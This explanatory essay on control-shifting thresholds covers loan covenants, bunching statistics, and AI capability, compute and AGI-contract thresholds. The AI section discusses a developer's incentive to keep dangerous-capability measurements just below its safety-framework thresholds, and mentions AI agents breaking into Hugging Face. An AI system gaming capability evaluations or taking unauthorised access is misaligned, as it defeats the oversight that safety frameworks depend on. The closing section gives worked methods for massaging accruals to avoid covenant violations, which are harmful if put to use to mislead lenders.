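# How firms and AI developers can stay just short of thresholds that shift control

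## How a threshold shifts control and why a firm would stop just short of it

A control-shifting threshold is a set value of a measured quantity at which decision rights pass to another party, or at which new constraints bind the party that held them. The most familiar examples are in loan contracts. A bank lends to a company on condition that the company's debt stays below, for example, three and a half times its yearly earnings. If the ratio goes higher, the bank gains a say in how managers run the company. Regulators put heavier duties on banks above a certain size. More recently, developers of advanced AI systems have adopted policies that require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Legislators have written laws that apply above a given amount of computing, and at least one very large contract between AI companies depended on a technological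 milestone.

The metric is the quantity compared with the threshold. Very often the party that computes the metric also loses something when it crosses the line, and so has a reason to keep it on the safe side. Metric management is any choice made for that reason, whether or not it breaks a rule. It can mean falsifying accounts or making a sensible decision to pay off some debt. Loans show the motive most clearly, because researchers have measured what borrowers lose when they cross a threshold.

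### What a lender may do after a violation

A covenant is a promise in a loan contract. Some covenants require the borrower to do things, such as pay its taxes, and others forbid things, such as selling off assets. A financial covenant requires a financial measure to stay within a limit. The measure is usually a ratio based on EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Nearly every private loan has at least one financial covenant. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) cites a figure of 96%.

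A borrower that goes past the limit commits a covenant violation, also called a technical default, even if it has made every payment on time. The lender may then demand the whole loan back at once and cancel any credit the borrower has not yet drawn. In practice, lenders almost always waive the violation and use the threat of demanding repayment to get new terms.

Nini and colleagues describe Digital Generation Systems, a company that was over its leverage limit at the end of September 2005. Its lenders granted a waiver in November. In return, they cut its credit line from $15.0m to $4.5m, raised the interest margin by one percentage point, tightened the limits on dividends and halved the capital spending they allowed. They also began to check that spending every quarter instead of every year. The company did not mention any danger of a missed payment in its filing, and its cash flows were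 very strong the following year.

Studies with larger samples found much the same. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Control Rights and Capital Structure*, found that creditors raise interest rates and reduce credit after violations, yet borrowers seldom move to another lender. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, found that capital spending falls by about 13% from its earlier level after a violation. They also stress that the size of the breach makes no difference to the lender's rights. A firm that has promised to keep a net worth of at least $1bn hands over the same rights at $999m as at $700m.

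Managers have their own reasons to fear a violation. Nini and colleagues found that the chance of a company forcing out its chief executive is around 1.5% a quarter in the year before a violation, rises above 3% in the quarter of the violation, and reaches roughly 4% in the next. Yet shareholders seem to do well. In the same data, operating cash flow recovered after violations, and the shares of violating firms beat their risk-adjusted benchmarks by about 5% a year. So managers, who decide how to report earnings and when to spend money, may lose a lot from a violation that is good for shareholders on average.

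Violations are also common. Between 4% and 9% of American public firms were in violation in any given quarter from 1996 to 2008, and nearly 40% were at some point. One reason is that lenders leave little slack between the metric and its threshold. Chava and Roberts found that, at the start of a loan, average slack was about 1.1 standard deviations of the firm's own current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts) for covenants on that ratio, and about 0.7 standard deviations for covenants on net worth. A firm can use up that much slack in an ordinary run of bad quarters.

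### Maintenance and incurrence covenants

A maintenance covenant requires the borrower to keep a financial ratio within a limit at every test, usually every quarter. An incurrence covenant applies only when the borrower wants to take a listed action, such as paying a dividend, borrowing more or buying another company.

*High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli, 2023) explains the difference between maintenance and incurrence covenants with two otherwise identical companies. Each has a $100 loan and a limit of five times EBITDA. Earnings then drop sharply. Company A has a maintenance covenant, so it is in technical default and control rights shift to its creditors. Company B has an incurrence covenant and remains in compliance as long as it takes none of the actions the covenant lists. Nobody gains the right to intervene in B's management, but B can't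 take those actions until its ratio comes back down.

Incurrence covenants are typical of "cov-lite" loans. These loans' share of the American market for loans to heavily indebted companies grew from 17% in 2007 to more than 86% in the third quarter of 2021. Many contracts have both incurrence and maintenance covenants. In the loans that Bräuning and colleagues collected, the average limit on the ratio of debt to EBITDA was 3.6 for incurrence covenants and 4.4 for maintenance covenants. A borrower with both limits at those averages would lose some freedom of action if its ratio rose above 3.6, and would have to deal with its creditors if it rose above 4.4.

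Crossing a threshold can evidently hurt a firm considerably even when no one else gains control. Bräuning and colleagues compared firms close to covenant thresholds on either side and found that the investment rate dropped by 1.83 percentage points when an incurrence covenant took effect, against 1 point for a maintenance covenant over the same period. This goes against the common view, which they attribute to policymakers among others, that incurrence covenants are weak because they leave control where it was. The sample is small (277 loans from 2017 to 2019) and runs through the pandemic, though the result also holds in the pre-pandemic data.

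### A firm that is $4m short

Suppose a firm owes $350m under a loan with a maintenance covenant that limits debt to 3.5 times EBITDA. Shortly before the test date, the firm expects EBITDA of $96m. Its ratio would be 350/96, or about 3.65, which would violate the covenant.

To get back within the limit of 3.5, the firm can raise EBITDA by $4m to $100m, which is enough to support its $350m of debt. Or it can keep EBITDA at $96m and repay $14m, bringing debt down to 3.5 × 96 = $336m. (Repaying out of cash helps only if the contract counts debt before subtracting cash, since net debt would not change.) A dollar of extra EBITDA closes as much of the gap as $3.50 of repayment, which makes raising the earnings figure attractive.

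Is it worth the trouble? Let K be what the firm's managers expect to lose if control shifts: the fees and the higher interest, the projects they would have to drop, the risk to their jobs. Let g be the gap in EBITDA, and suppose that closing it costs c·g². The square is there because the first million is cheap and later ones are not. A manager short by $1m can delay some hiring, whereas one short by $10m may have to shut something that makes money. There is no point in closing half the gap, since the lender's rights are the same either way. So the firm either goes all the way to the line or stays put, and it goes to the line when

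c·g² < K, which is the same as g < √(K/c).

If K = $9m and c = 0.25, with amounts in millions of dollars, the firm will close any gap below √(9/0.25) = $6m. Our firm's gap of $4m costs 0.25 × 4² = $4m to close, well below the $9m it would lose by violating the threshold. A gap of $7m would cost $12.25m to close, so a firm that far out does better to accept the violation and talk to its lenders.

Suppose 21 such firms have the same debt and the same limit. Without any action, their EBITDA would be $90m, $91m and so on up to $110m. The firms from $90m to $93m are too far below $100m to move, so they report those figures. The firm at $94m is indifferent. The five firms from $95m to $99m all move up to $100m, joining the one already there. An observer who sees only the reported figures finds no firms from $95m to $99m, six at $100m, and one at each step above. This is bunching: an excess of cases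 just on the safe side of a threshold, usually with a shortage just beyond it. It is evidence about the group, because the observer can't tell which of the six firms would have reached $100m without acting. The algebra doesn't establish how much real borrowers bunch, which is an empirical question.

The largest gap the firm will close rises with the square root of K and falls with the square root of c. If K rises fourfold to $36m, the limit doubles to $12m. If c rises fourfold to 1, say because auditors have become stricter, the limit halves to $3m. If K falls to $1m because the lender is known to waive violations on easy terms, the limit is only $2m, and our firm, which is $4m short, lets the violation happen.

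K differs a lot between borrowers. In Chava and Roberts's data, quarterly investment fell after a violation by 1.7% of capital at firms that were new to their lender and by 0.2% at firms with a long relationship. It fell by 2.3% at firms with a single lender and by 0.3% at firms with a large group of lenders. If these cuts are a fair guide to what managers fear, the temptation to stay just short of the threshold should be strongest where the lender is new or the only one.

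So far the firm has known its final figure exactly. Real managers don't, because a customer may return goods or an auditor may disagree about a provision. Suppose the final figure differs from the planned one by a normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of $1m. With the same K and c, the cheapest plan for the firm with a $4m gap is now to aim above the threshold, adding about $4.9m to target $100.9m. Even then, it ends up in violation about one time in five. A firm that already expects to comply, at $100.5m, should add about $1.3m as insurance. The largest gap worth closing shrinks from $6m to about $4.5m, since a firm that pays to close the gap may still lose control. As a result, some firms end up just in violation, and the cluster of compliant firms is more spread out and sits slightly further inside the threshold.

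### Earnings targets and the model of Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser

The simple model ignores that much of what a firm adds to this year's earnings comes out of next year's. Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999) built a model around this tradeoff in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*. Their thresholds are targets for reported profit (a profit above zero, last year's profit, and stock analysts' forecast). The problem has a similar structure, although meeting a target affects a manager's bonus or job rather than whether a lender gains control.

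An executive works for two periods. In the first, true earnings are L₁ and the executive adds an amount M₁, which may be negative, so outsiders see R₁ = L₁ + M₁. In the second, reported earnings are R₂ = L₂ − k(M₁), where k is zero when M₁ is zero and rises more and more steeply as M₁ grows. Adding a dollar to first-period earnings lowers second-period reported earnings by more than a dollar. Each period the executive's pay is β times reported earnings, plus a bonus γ if reported earnings at least match the previous period's. In the worked example, β is 1, γ is 10, true earnings have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, k(M) = eᴹ − 1, and the first-period target is zero.

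The solution has a cut-off, Z, that plays the same role as √(K/c). When earnings fall between Z and the target, the executive borrows just enough from next year to reach the target. This leaves a gap in reported earnings just below the target and a cluster at it, as in the covenant example. When Degeorge and colleagues simulated 20,000 draws with an executive who was unsure of true earnings, the gap became a dip and the peak moved slightly above the target.

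Two of their predictions have no counterpart in the simple model. An executive who is too far below the target to reach it makes the year look even worse (accountants call this taking a big bath), because that lowers next year's target and saves earnings for next year. An executive slightly above the target holds earnings back for the same reasons. Both predictions depend partly on this year's result affecting next year's target. A covenant limit normally comes from the contract, not from last quarter's ratio, so these motives should be weaker for borrowers. But a firm that is going to be in violation anyway could still push costs into the bad quarter and start the next one with fewer costs.

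In the model, executives manage earnings less when the bonus shrinks relative to the ordinary pay they get for earnings, so there is less bunching at the threshold. They manage this year's earnings more when next year's are more uncertain, because borrowing from next year's earnings is then less likely to be what makes them miss next year's bonus. Uncertainty about the current figure has the opposite effect in the covenant example, where it discourages firms with larger gaps from trying to close them.

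Degeorge and colleagues then looked at quarterly reports from 5,387 firms between 1974 and 1996 and found the predicted pattern at each of the three targets, most strongly at zero profit. Firms that had probably boosted their earnings past a target also did worse afterwards than comparable firms, which fits the idea that they had borrowed earnings from later periods. The study did not identify what the firms had changed. A pile in the data could come from creative accounting, from real actions (changes in what a firm does, such as cutting prices to bring sales forward), or both.

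### The three kinds of AI threshold

Applying this reasoning to AI developers requires knowing who sets the threshold, who measures against it, who decides that it has been crossed, and what happens next. These differ between capability thresholds, compute thresholds and contract milestones.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger protection or a halt. The framework is the developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels such as High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote this definition and decides whether a model meets it. In August 2026, *Pacing model development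 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might meet it. Two weeks later, after further tests, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet the threshold and would need stronger safeguards.

These judgments are subject to some oversight, but it comes from bodies inside or closely tied to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions on whether protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

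Crossing a threshold brings a set of duties. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity, it trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, ran automated monitors over the traffic and sent high-risk requests to a less capable model, as its *Cyber Safety* page explains. OpenAI described the step as precautionary and expected it to affect a very small portion of traffic, so K was probably modest. K looks larger for Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, and OpenAI still declared the crossing. In both cases a developer publicly crossed its own threshold, and these cases deserve as much weight as any suspicion that a developer might avoid doing so. However, they aren't evidence about models that a developer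 has judged to be below the threshold.

Compute thresholds work differently. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and legislatures in the European Union and California have written thresholds for it into law. The developer runs the machines, so it is the one in a position to count the operations, though which operations to include is a separate question. Once there is a count, deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold mostly means comparing two numbers, though a regulator may dispute the developer's figure. If the model has crossed, the developer takes on legal duties that a public authority enforces.

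The best-known contract milestone was the "AGI clause" between OpenAI and Microsoft. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which the clause described as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Reaching AGI could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology. The two companies set this threshold together, but until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached it, Fortune (2025) reported. The companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. Microsoft (2025) also secured rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI, so a declaration then threatened its exclusivity more than its access. In April 2026 the companies dropped the clause. Microsoft's licence, now non-exclusive,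 runs through 2032 however far the technology advances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

| Threshold | Who sets the line | Who measures | Who decides it was crossed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance covenant | Borrower and lender | Borrower, in regular reports to the lender | The contract's formula; the lender can contest the figures | Lender may call in the loan or demand new terms |
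| Capability threshold (OpenAI) | The developer | The developer | The developer | Developer must add safeguards or hold the model back |
| Compute threshold | Legislature | The developer | Mostly arithmetic; a regulator may dispute it | Legal duties for the developer |
| AGI clause, from October 2025 | The two companies | No agreed test in the joint statement | OpenAI declares, expert panel verifies | Microsoft loses exclusivity |

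The borrower, like the AI developer, does its own measuring. Chava and Roberts note that borrowers file periodic compliance reports and must tell the lender at once about a breach. But the comparison with lending is only partial, because after a breach the lender, an outsider with money at stake, has a contractual right to act. Safety frameworks generally give no outsider a comparable right. The developer promises to do more work, or to wait, and keeps the authority to decide whether it has done enough. It can also rewrite the framework, as OpenAI was doing in August 2026 after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

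Incurrence covenants are the closer match to a developer's framework because they also impose restrictions without shifting control, and they still have large effects on what firms do. But a creditor can enforce an incurrence covenant. If a developer ignores its own framework, the consequences depend on harm to its reputation, the reaction of its staff and any laws that apply, and they may be serious or slight.

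For capability thresholds, K is the cost of safeguards, delay, and ground lost to competitors. Losing ground seems to weigh heavily. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models came at a competitive cost, and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. The cost of closing a gap, c, is harder to estimate, because dangerous ability is not a single number like EBITDA and a developer can choose among many ways to test for it.

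The AGI clause created the opposite incentive. OpenAI could declare that the threshold had been crossed, and Microsoft stood to lose if it did. OpenAI's incentive, if any, was therefore to declare early, and a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Irish Times that the new deal removed "the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". A firm can be expected to stop just short of a threshold only when it controls the metric and would lose by crossing it.

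OpenAI has since proposed changing who sets the line, the subject of the first row of questions. It wants all developers to share standards that include capability limits, and each company to show that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes a limit. Shared limits would reduce the competitive part of K, since a careful developer would no longer fall behind a careless one. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

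## Evidence that borrowers gather just inside covenant limits

Accounting researchers use the term "debt covenant hypothesis" for the idea that managers act to avoid covenant violations. If it is right, borrowers should bunch just inside their limits. This prediction is hard to check because researchers rarely know how far a firm is from its limit.

### Dichev and Skinner's test

Early studies had few actual contracts, so they often used leverage, a firm's debt relative to its size, as a stand-in for closeness to a covenant limit. Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, used Dealscan, a commercial database of private loan agreements that records the limits themselves. This gave them a larger and more representative sample and let them measure directly how close firms were to their limits.

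A firm's slack is the figure in its published accounts minus the minimum its loan requires. A firm with a current ratio of 1.25 and a required minimum of 1.20 has slack of 0.05. If the covenant sets a maximum, the firm's figure is subtracted from the limit instead, so that negative slack always means a violation. Dichev and Skinner concentrated on covenants on the current ratio and net worth because contracts seemed to define these in much the same way. Covenants on EBITDA vary more, since each contract has its own list of costs that the borrower may add back.

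They found clear support for the hypothesis, with unusually few loans having slightly negative slack and unusually many having slack at zero or slightly above. They also found that lenders set covenants tightly and use them as "trip wires", which let the lender examine the firm early, while there is still something to protect. Violations were therefore fairly common, and many of the violating firms were not in financial distress. Leverage was a rather noisy indicator of how close a firm was to its limits.

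Tight covenant limits make this clustering harder to interpret. They leave many ordinary firms close enough to the limit that a small adjustment keeps them inside it. But when lenders set limits near firms' current figures, firms will also cluster just inside those limits without making any adjustment.

### How to test for a break

A histogram of slack sorts firms into bins of equal width, with zero as the boundary between two of them. Some bins will have low counts by chance, so researchers need a rule for deciding when a dip is too deep to be luck. The usual rule comes from Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), who studied firms that avoid reporting small losses. They compared the count in a bin with the average count of the two bins beside it, which is roughly what a smooth distribution would give.

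Let N be the total number of observations and pᵢ the share of them in bin i. The variance of the difference between the count in bin i and the average of its neighbours is approximately

N·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + ¼·N·(pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ₊₁)(1 − pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ₊₁).

The test statistic, called the standardised difference, is the actual count minus the expected count, divided by the square root of this variance. If the distribution is smooth, the statistic should fall between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time.

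Take 1,000 observations and a bin of 20 that sits between bins of 60 and 50. The expected count is 55, so the bin is 35 short. The first part of the variance is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 19.6, and the second is ¼ × 1,000 × 0.11 × 0.89 = 24.5. They add up to 44.1, which has a square root of 6.64, and −35/6.64 is about −5.3. Chance would almost never produce a dip that deep. (The formula leaves out a small term for the fact that a firm in one bin can't be in another. Including it changes the answer to −5.1.)

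The test overstates the effect when firms move between neighboring bins, because it takes each bin's expected count from the average of the bins on either side. Suppose every bin would hold 40 firms if none moved, and 20 firms move from just beyond the limit to just inside it. The counts across the limit are now 40, 20, 60 and 40. The bin just beyond the limit has an expected count of 50, so it appears to be missing 30 firms when only 20 left. The bin just inside has an expected count of 30, so it appears to have 30 extra firms when only 20 arrived. The next bin further inside also looks 10 short, though no firm left it. A shortage on one side of the limit can therefore make an ordinary count on the other side look like an excess.

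The result also depends on bin width. In the same example, with 1,000 observations, the standardised difference for the shortage is about −4.6. Doubling the bin width shrinks it to about −3.1, because each bin then mixes firms that moved with firms that were never near the limit. Very narrow bins hold so few firms that the counts are noisy. A common formula sets the width at twice the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the data) divided by the cube root of the number of observations, but it does not account for how precisely managers can hit a target.

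McCrary (2008) proposed a test that keeps the two sides apart. It divides the data into fine bins, none of which straddles the limit, and fits a smooth curve to the bin heights on each side separately. The curves give two estimates of the density exactly at the limit, f₊ from the inside and f₋ from beyond. The test statistic is the log difference, ln f₊ − ln f₋, divided by its standard error, which is approximately

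√[(24/5)·(1/f₊ + 1/f₋)/(N·h)],

where h is the width of the window on each side. Say that 1,000 firms include 300 with slack between zero and 25% of the limit and 100 that are beyond it by up to 25%, evenly spread in both cases. Then f₊ is 1.2, f₋ is 0.4, and the log difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. The standard error is about 0.25, so the statistic is about 4.3. A pile on one side no longer contaminates the estimate for the other.

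Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018) developed a test that does not use bins. It uses the running total of firms as slack rises from lowest to highest. The slope of that running total is the density, so a sudden change of slope at zero means a break in the density. The user still has to choose how wide a window to examine, but not where to put bin boundaries.

### The missing break in debt-to-EBITDA covenants

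Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the original study twenty years later and got consistent results. They then varied the bin width, the way of calculating slack and the statistical test. The original conclusion generally held for the original period, although it was sensitive to bin width. It also held when they extended the analysis to 2000–2019.

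The exception was debt to EBITDA, the most common financial covenant, where Bordeman and Demerjian found no support for the hypothesis. This is a serious gap because lenders had by then largely moved away from covenants on balance-sheet items such as net worth, so the evidence of bunching came from covenants that were becoming less important. They suggest that firms' incentives and ability to avoid a violation vary by covenant.

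That explanation is a little odd, because EBITDA leaves so much room for judgment that firms would presumably find it easier to manage than net worth. The other possibility is that firms do gather inside their debt-to-EBITDA limits but the databases can't show it.

### Reading the true figures out of company filings

*Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations*, an anonymised 2024 manuscript, tests this possibility with figures that firms themselves disclosed. Some American companies publish both the limit in their loan and the ratio they reported to the lender. The researchers read 1,000 randomly chosen annual reports and found both numbers in 139. They used the wording of those reports to build a text search, ran it over 93,092 quarterly and annual filings from 2000 to 2016, and checked the results by hand. This produced 9,799 quarterly observations from 712 firms.

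They then calculated slack for the same firms in the usual way, with limits from Dealscan and accounting data from Compustat, a database of company accounts. For each covenant they used the standard definitions that Demerjian and Owens (2016) drew up in *Measuring the probability of financial covenant violation in private debt contracts* to keep such errors small. Across 14,623 covenant tests, the database method produced 2,854 apparent violations, while the firms' own figures showed 158. Almost 96% of the apparent violations never happened. The databases missed only 35 real violations.

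The covenants that Dichev and Skinner had chosen for their simplicity did little better, as about nine in ten apparent violations were false. More than 95% of the false violations of current ratio covenants came from contracts that let the borrower count unused credit as a current asset, which ordinary accounting does not allow. Chaparral Energy, an oil and gas company, had to keep a current ratio of at least 1.0 in 2007. Its ratio was 0.69 in its published accounts but 1.49 under the contract's definition.

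According to the true figures, in a sample that combined current ratio, net worth and debt-to-EBITDA covenants, 30.0% of observations were inside the limit by up to a quarter of its value, and only 0.6% were beyond it by up to a quarter. Database estimates for a larger group of firms put 18.8% and 12.4% in the same two ranges. The test of Cattaneo and colleagues showed a clear break at the limit in the distribution of true slack, but none in the distribution of estimated slack.

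The most useful comparison covers debt to EBITDA alone, with bins 2.8% of the limit wide and 7,480 observations. The researchers calculated slack in three ways for the same sample. (The two outer counts in each row follow from the averages they give.)

| Ratio used | Limit used | Second bin beyond | Just beyond | Just inside | Second bin inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's filing | Firm's filing | 4 | 1 | 73 | 96 |
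| Database estimate | Firm's filing | 122 | 140 | 155 | 214 |
| Database estimate | Database | 121 | 118 | 97 | 160 |

Correcting the limits isn't enough to bring out the break. It appears only when the ratio also comes from the firm's own filing, so the database's version of the ratio is what hides it. This goes a long way towards explaining Bordeman and Demerjian's missing result. (For the bin just beyond the limit in the first row, the manuscript prints a standardised difference of −3.82. That figure matches the variance of the neighbouring bin. With the bin's own variance, the formula gives about −8.4. Both are far outside the range of chance.)

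The earlier example of 21 firms, with six at $100m of EBITDA and none from $95m to $99m, shows how measurement error does this. Suppose the contract lets firms add back the cost of paying staff in shares, but the database figures leave out this adjustment. If the six firms have added back $0m, $1m, $2m, $3m, $4m and $5m, the database lists them at $100m, $99m, $98m, $97m, $96m and $95m. The gap fills, the pile disappears, and five compliant firms look like violators.

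Errors of this kind blur a break in the distribution. They are unlikely to create one at zero, because they don't depend on where the limit is. This lends some support to Dichev and Skinner's original finding, which appeared despite noisy data.

### A cliff, and three other ways to get one

The counts for debt to EBITDA don't look quite like bunching. They fall from 73 cases in the bin just inside the limit to one in the bin just beyond it, but the next bin further inside holds 96, so there is no peak at the limit. The test does show an excess just inside, with a standardised difference of 2.5, but only because the expected count of 48.5 is the average of 96 and the single case beyond the limit, which is the flaw described above. The wide bins have the same shape, with 30.0% of observations in the range nearest the limit and 39.2% in the next.

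The lack of a spike just inside the limit doesn't rule out metric management, since firms' uncertainty about their final figures would also spread them out. But a spike would have been stronger evidence, because some innocent explanations can account for fewer firms on one side of the limit without predicting more on the other.

One such explanation is that the lender raised the limit before the borrower exceeded it. Ruby Tuesday, a restaurant chain, signed a loan in February 2007 with a limit of 3.25 on its ratio of debt to a version of EBITDA. An amendment in May 2008 raised the limit to 4.5 for the quarter ending that December, when the ratio was 4.22. The firm therefore appears in the hand-collected data as about 6% inside its limit, though its ratio was well above the original one.

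The researchers checked how often this happens by comparing each ratio with the limit from the quarter before. Using the earlier limit raised the number of violations from 93 to 189 in 12,892 tests, and from 27 to 85 for debt to EBITDA. So changes to the limit within the last quarter account for about half of all avoided and actual violations, and about two-thirds of those for debt to EBITDA. The researchers describe this as moderate evidence of early loosening, which seems slightly understated. Their check also goes back only one quarter, so it could miss a change made as early as Ruby Tuesday's. Against the limits that Dealscan recorded for the loans, the true ratios would have been in violation 943 times instead of 158. The 943 includes database errors and changes that the contract had scheduled from the start, so it is closer to an upper bound than an estimate.

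Firms might also report their ratios only when the ratios look good. American securities rules require firms to disclose when they have breached a covenant or probably will, but firms still have some choice about how much detail to give. The regulator sent more than 1,400 comments about covenants between 2005 and 2016. Stice (2018), in *The market response to implied debt covenant violations*, points out that managers often obtain a waiver or new terms before they have to disclose a violation.

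Of 61,303 filings that mentioned whether the firm was in compliance, 5,502, or about 9%, reported that it was not. Among firms that printed their actual ratios, the figure was about 1%, which is suspiciously low. It is well below even the lowest quarterly rate that Nini and colleagues found for public firms.

The researchers note that firms that start publishing their ratios rarely stop, and that the share of firms doing so stays about the same in the two years around a violation. They found only 152 cases in which a firm stopped after publishing its ratios for four quarters in a row. In 133 of these, the firm still stated whether it was in compliance, and the firms in the other 19 were no more likely to report a violation in the following year. This is decent evidence that firms don't stop publishing their ratios to hide bad news, but it doesn't explain the difference between 1% and 9%.

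Selection may exaggerate the drop in observations at the debt-to-EBITDA limit. The sample with the wide bins has 64 violations in 6,065 observations and would need about 590, roughly nine times as many, to reach a 9% violation rate. If the missing violators were distributed like those in the data, the narrow bin just beyond the limit would have about nine cases instead of one, still far fewer than the 73 just inside. The drop would be much smaller if firms only slightly over the limit are the most likely to get a quiet waiver and leave out the ratio, which is plausible.

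The last rival explanation is the lender's choice of limit. No sensible lender writes a covenant that the borrower already violates, so every firm starts its loan inside the limit, and if lenders set limits tightly, most firms start only a little inside. A histogram of new loans by distance from the limit would therefore drop sharply at zero even if no manager had done anything to stay inside.

But firms' finances change after a loan begins, so a cliff that came only from where lenders first set the limit should fade. Chava and Roberts report average starting slack of 0.7 standard deviations for net worth and 1.1 for the current ratio. If a firm's later position were a random draw from a normal distribution around its starting point, about 24% of firms would be beyond the net worth limit and 14% beyond the current ratio limit. In the hand-collected data, the actual rates were 1.3% and 4.8%.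 The comparison is rough, because Chava and Roberts used database figures, which tend to understate slack, and because a profitable firm's net worth usually grows over time. Even so, where lenders first set the limit seems unlikely to explain the whole cliff. A better test would drop the first year of every loan and check whether the cliff remains.

My reading of these numbers would be too strong if it treated every missing violator as a firm that managed its ratio.

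Some borrowers renegotiated early, some probably kept their ratios from being published, and some had comfortable limits from the start. The sharp drop in the number of borrowers just past the limit still shows that a firm's recorded ratio depends on where the limit is, which would not happen if ratios simply drifted across it.

### What the cliff does to other research on covenants

Much of what economists believe about the effects of a violation comes from regression discontinuity designs, which compare firms that barely violated a covenant with firms that barely complied. If luck alone decided which side of the limit a firm ended up on, the two groups should be otherwise alike, and any later difference in investment must come from the violation. Chava and Roberts introduced this method to the study of covenants, and Bräuning and colleagues also compared firms close to their limits.

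The method fails if firms can choose which side of the covenant limit they fall on. Firms that barely comply may then have more cash, more cooperative lenders or more determined managers, and might have invested more anyway. They may also have cut investment beforehand to comply, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

*Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* reran Chava and Roberts's analysis with true slack. Across all firms, investment was still lower after a violation, by 0.7% of capital per quarter, but this was only marginally significant. When the researchers kept only firms within 100% of the limit, the drop shrank to 0.2%, and within 50% it disappeared. The difference came from firms far from the limit, but the method depends on a difference among firms close to it. The researchers conclude that the link between violations and lower investment is real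 but is not proof of cause and effect.

That warning is fair, but the new data can't show that violations have no effect. The sample contains only 64 violations, 35 of them within a quarter of the limit, so a sizeable drop in investment could easily go unnoticed. Evidence that lenders use their power after a violation also comes from outside this method. In one documented negotiation, Digital Generation Systems lost most of its credit line.

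The same manuscript disputes the claim that lenders usually overlook covenant violations. Research on lender forbearance had found that only about one in ten estimated violations appears in a firm's filings, and had inferred that lenders enforce covenants in about 10% of violations. If that were right, managers would have little reason to fear violations or manage their ratios. The researchers reproduced the 10% figure, but when they removed every supposed violation where the firm had stated that it was in compliance, the rate rose to 94%.

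This correction is nearly circular, because removing the firms that report compliance leaves almost only firms that report a violation, so the rate was bound to be high. A separate calculation using true slack is more convincing, and it also gives 94%. But it measures whether the firm disclosed the violation, not whether the lender acted on it, and firms that publish their ratios are unusually open. The evidence supports the conclusion that most of the violations lenders had supposedly forgiven never took place. The researchers also found no sign in the corrected data that lenders under pressure to meet their own earnings targets enforce more violations, although their estimate from true slack is too imprecise to rule this out.

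When a firm had a true violation, its shares fell by about 3.9% in the three days around the filing, and it was two and a half times as likely as usual to renegotiate its loan in the next quarter. Estimated violations had no measurable link with either outcome. The fall in the share price seems to conflict with the good returns that Nini and colleagues found after violations, but the two findings can both be true if the news of a violation alarms investors and the lender's intervention later helps the firm.

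### From the pattern to the means

Like the earnings data of Degeorge and colleagues, a histogram of covenant slack doesn't show how managers stayed on the right side of a threshold, so it can't distinguish a manager who misled the lender from one who did exactly what the lender hoped for.

*Do Debt Covenants Constrain Leverage Prior to Violation?* uses a change in American accounting rules, SFAS 160, that loosened some covenants without any decision by the borrower or the lender. Firms that had been close to a violation took on more debt afterwards, and financially healthy firms accounted for the increase. Evidently these firms had been borrowing less than they wanted because they had promised to, which is the most innocent form of metric management. This result doesn't depend on the shape of a histogram, so selective disclosure and cautious lenders can't easily explain it.

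Firms occasionally describe their methods. Vishay Intertechnology, a maker of electronic components, told investors in its 2010 annual report that it expected to stay in compliance and had "mechanisms, including deferral of capital expenditures and other discretionary spending" to help it do so. Putting off investment is a real action and could do more harm than a generous accounting estimate. Researchers have to look inside individual firms' accounts to tell such methods apart. *Earnings Management to Avoid Debt Covenant Violations and Future Performance* (Dyreng, Hillegeist and Penalva, 2022) paired firms that violated a covenant with firms that ran a similar risk but stayed inside the limit, and compared their accruals and real actions.

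## Accounting choices and real actions that keep a covenant ratio inside its limit

The firm in the earlier example owes $350m and expects EBITDA of $96m, but it needs $100m to stay within its limit of 3.5. Its managers can try to make up the $4m shortfall through accounting choices or by changing what the firm does. They have some discretion in the accounts because part of any earnings figure consists of accruals, which rest on estimates and not on cash received or paid in the period.

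### Finding $4m in the accounts

Suppose customers owe the firm $200m at the end of the year. The firm normally expects not to collect 3% of this, so it deducts $6m from earnings as a provision for bad debts. If managers lower the estimate to 2%, the deduction falls to $4m and EBITDA rises by $2m, although customers have paid no more. If 3% turns out to be right, the firm will have to deduct the other $2m next year.

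In December, the firm also delivers a machine that cost $3m to build and sells for $5m. The buyer will test it in January and could still reject it, so the firm would usually record the sale in January. By recording it in December, managers move the $2m margin from next year's EBITDA to this year's. The firm now reports EBITDA of $100m and complies with the covenant, although its debt and cash are unchanged.

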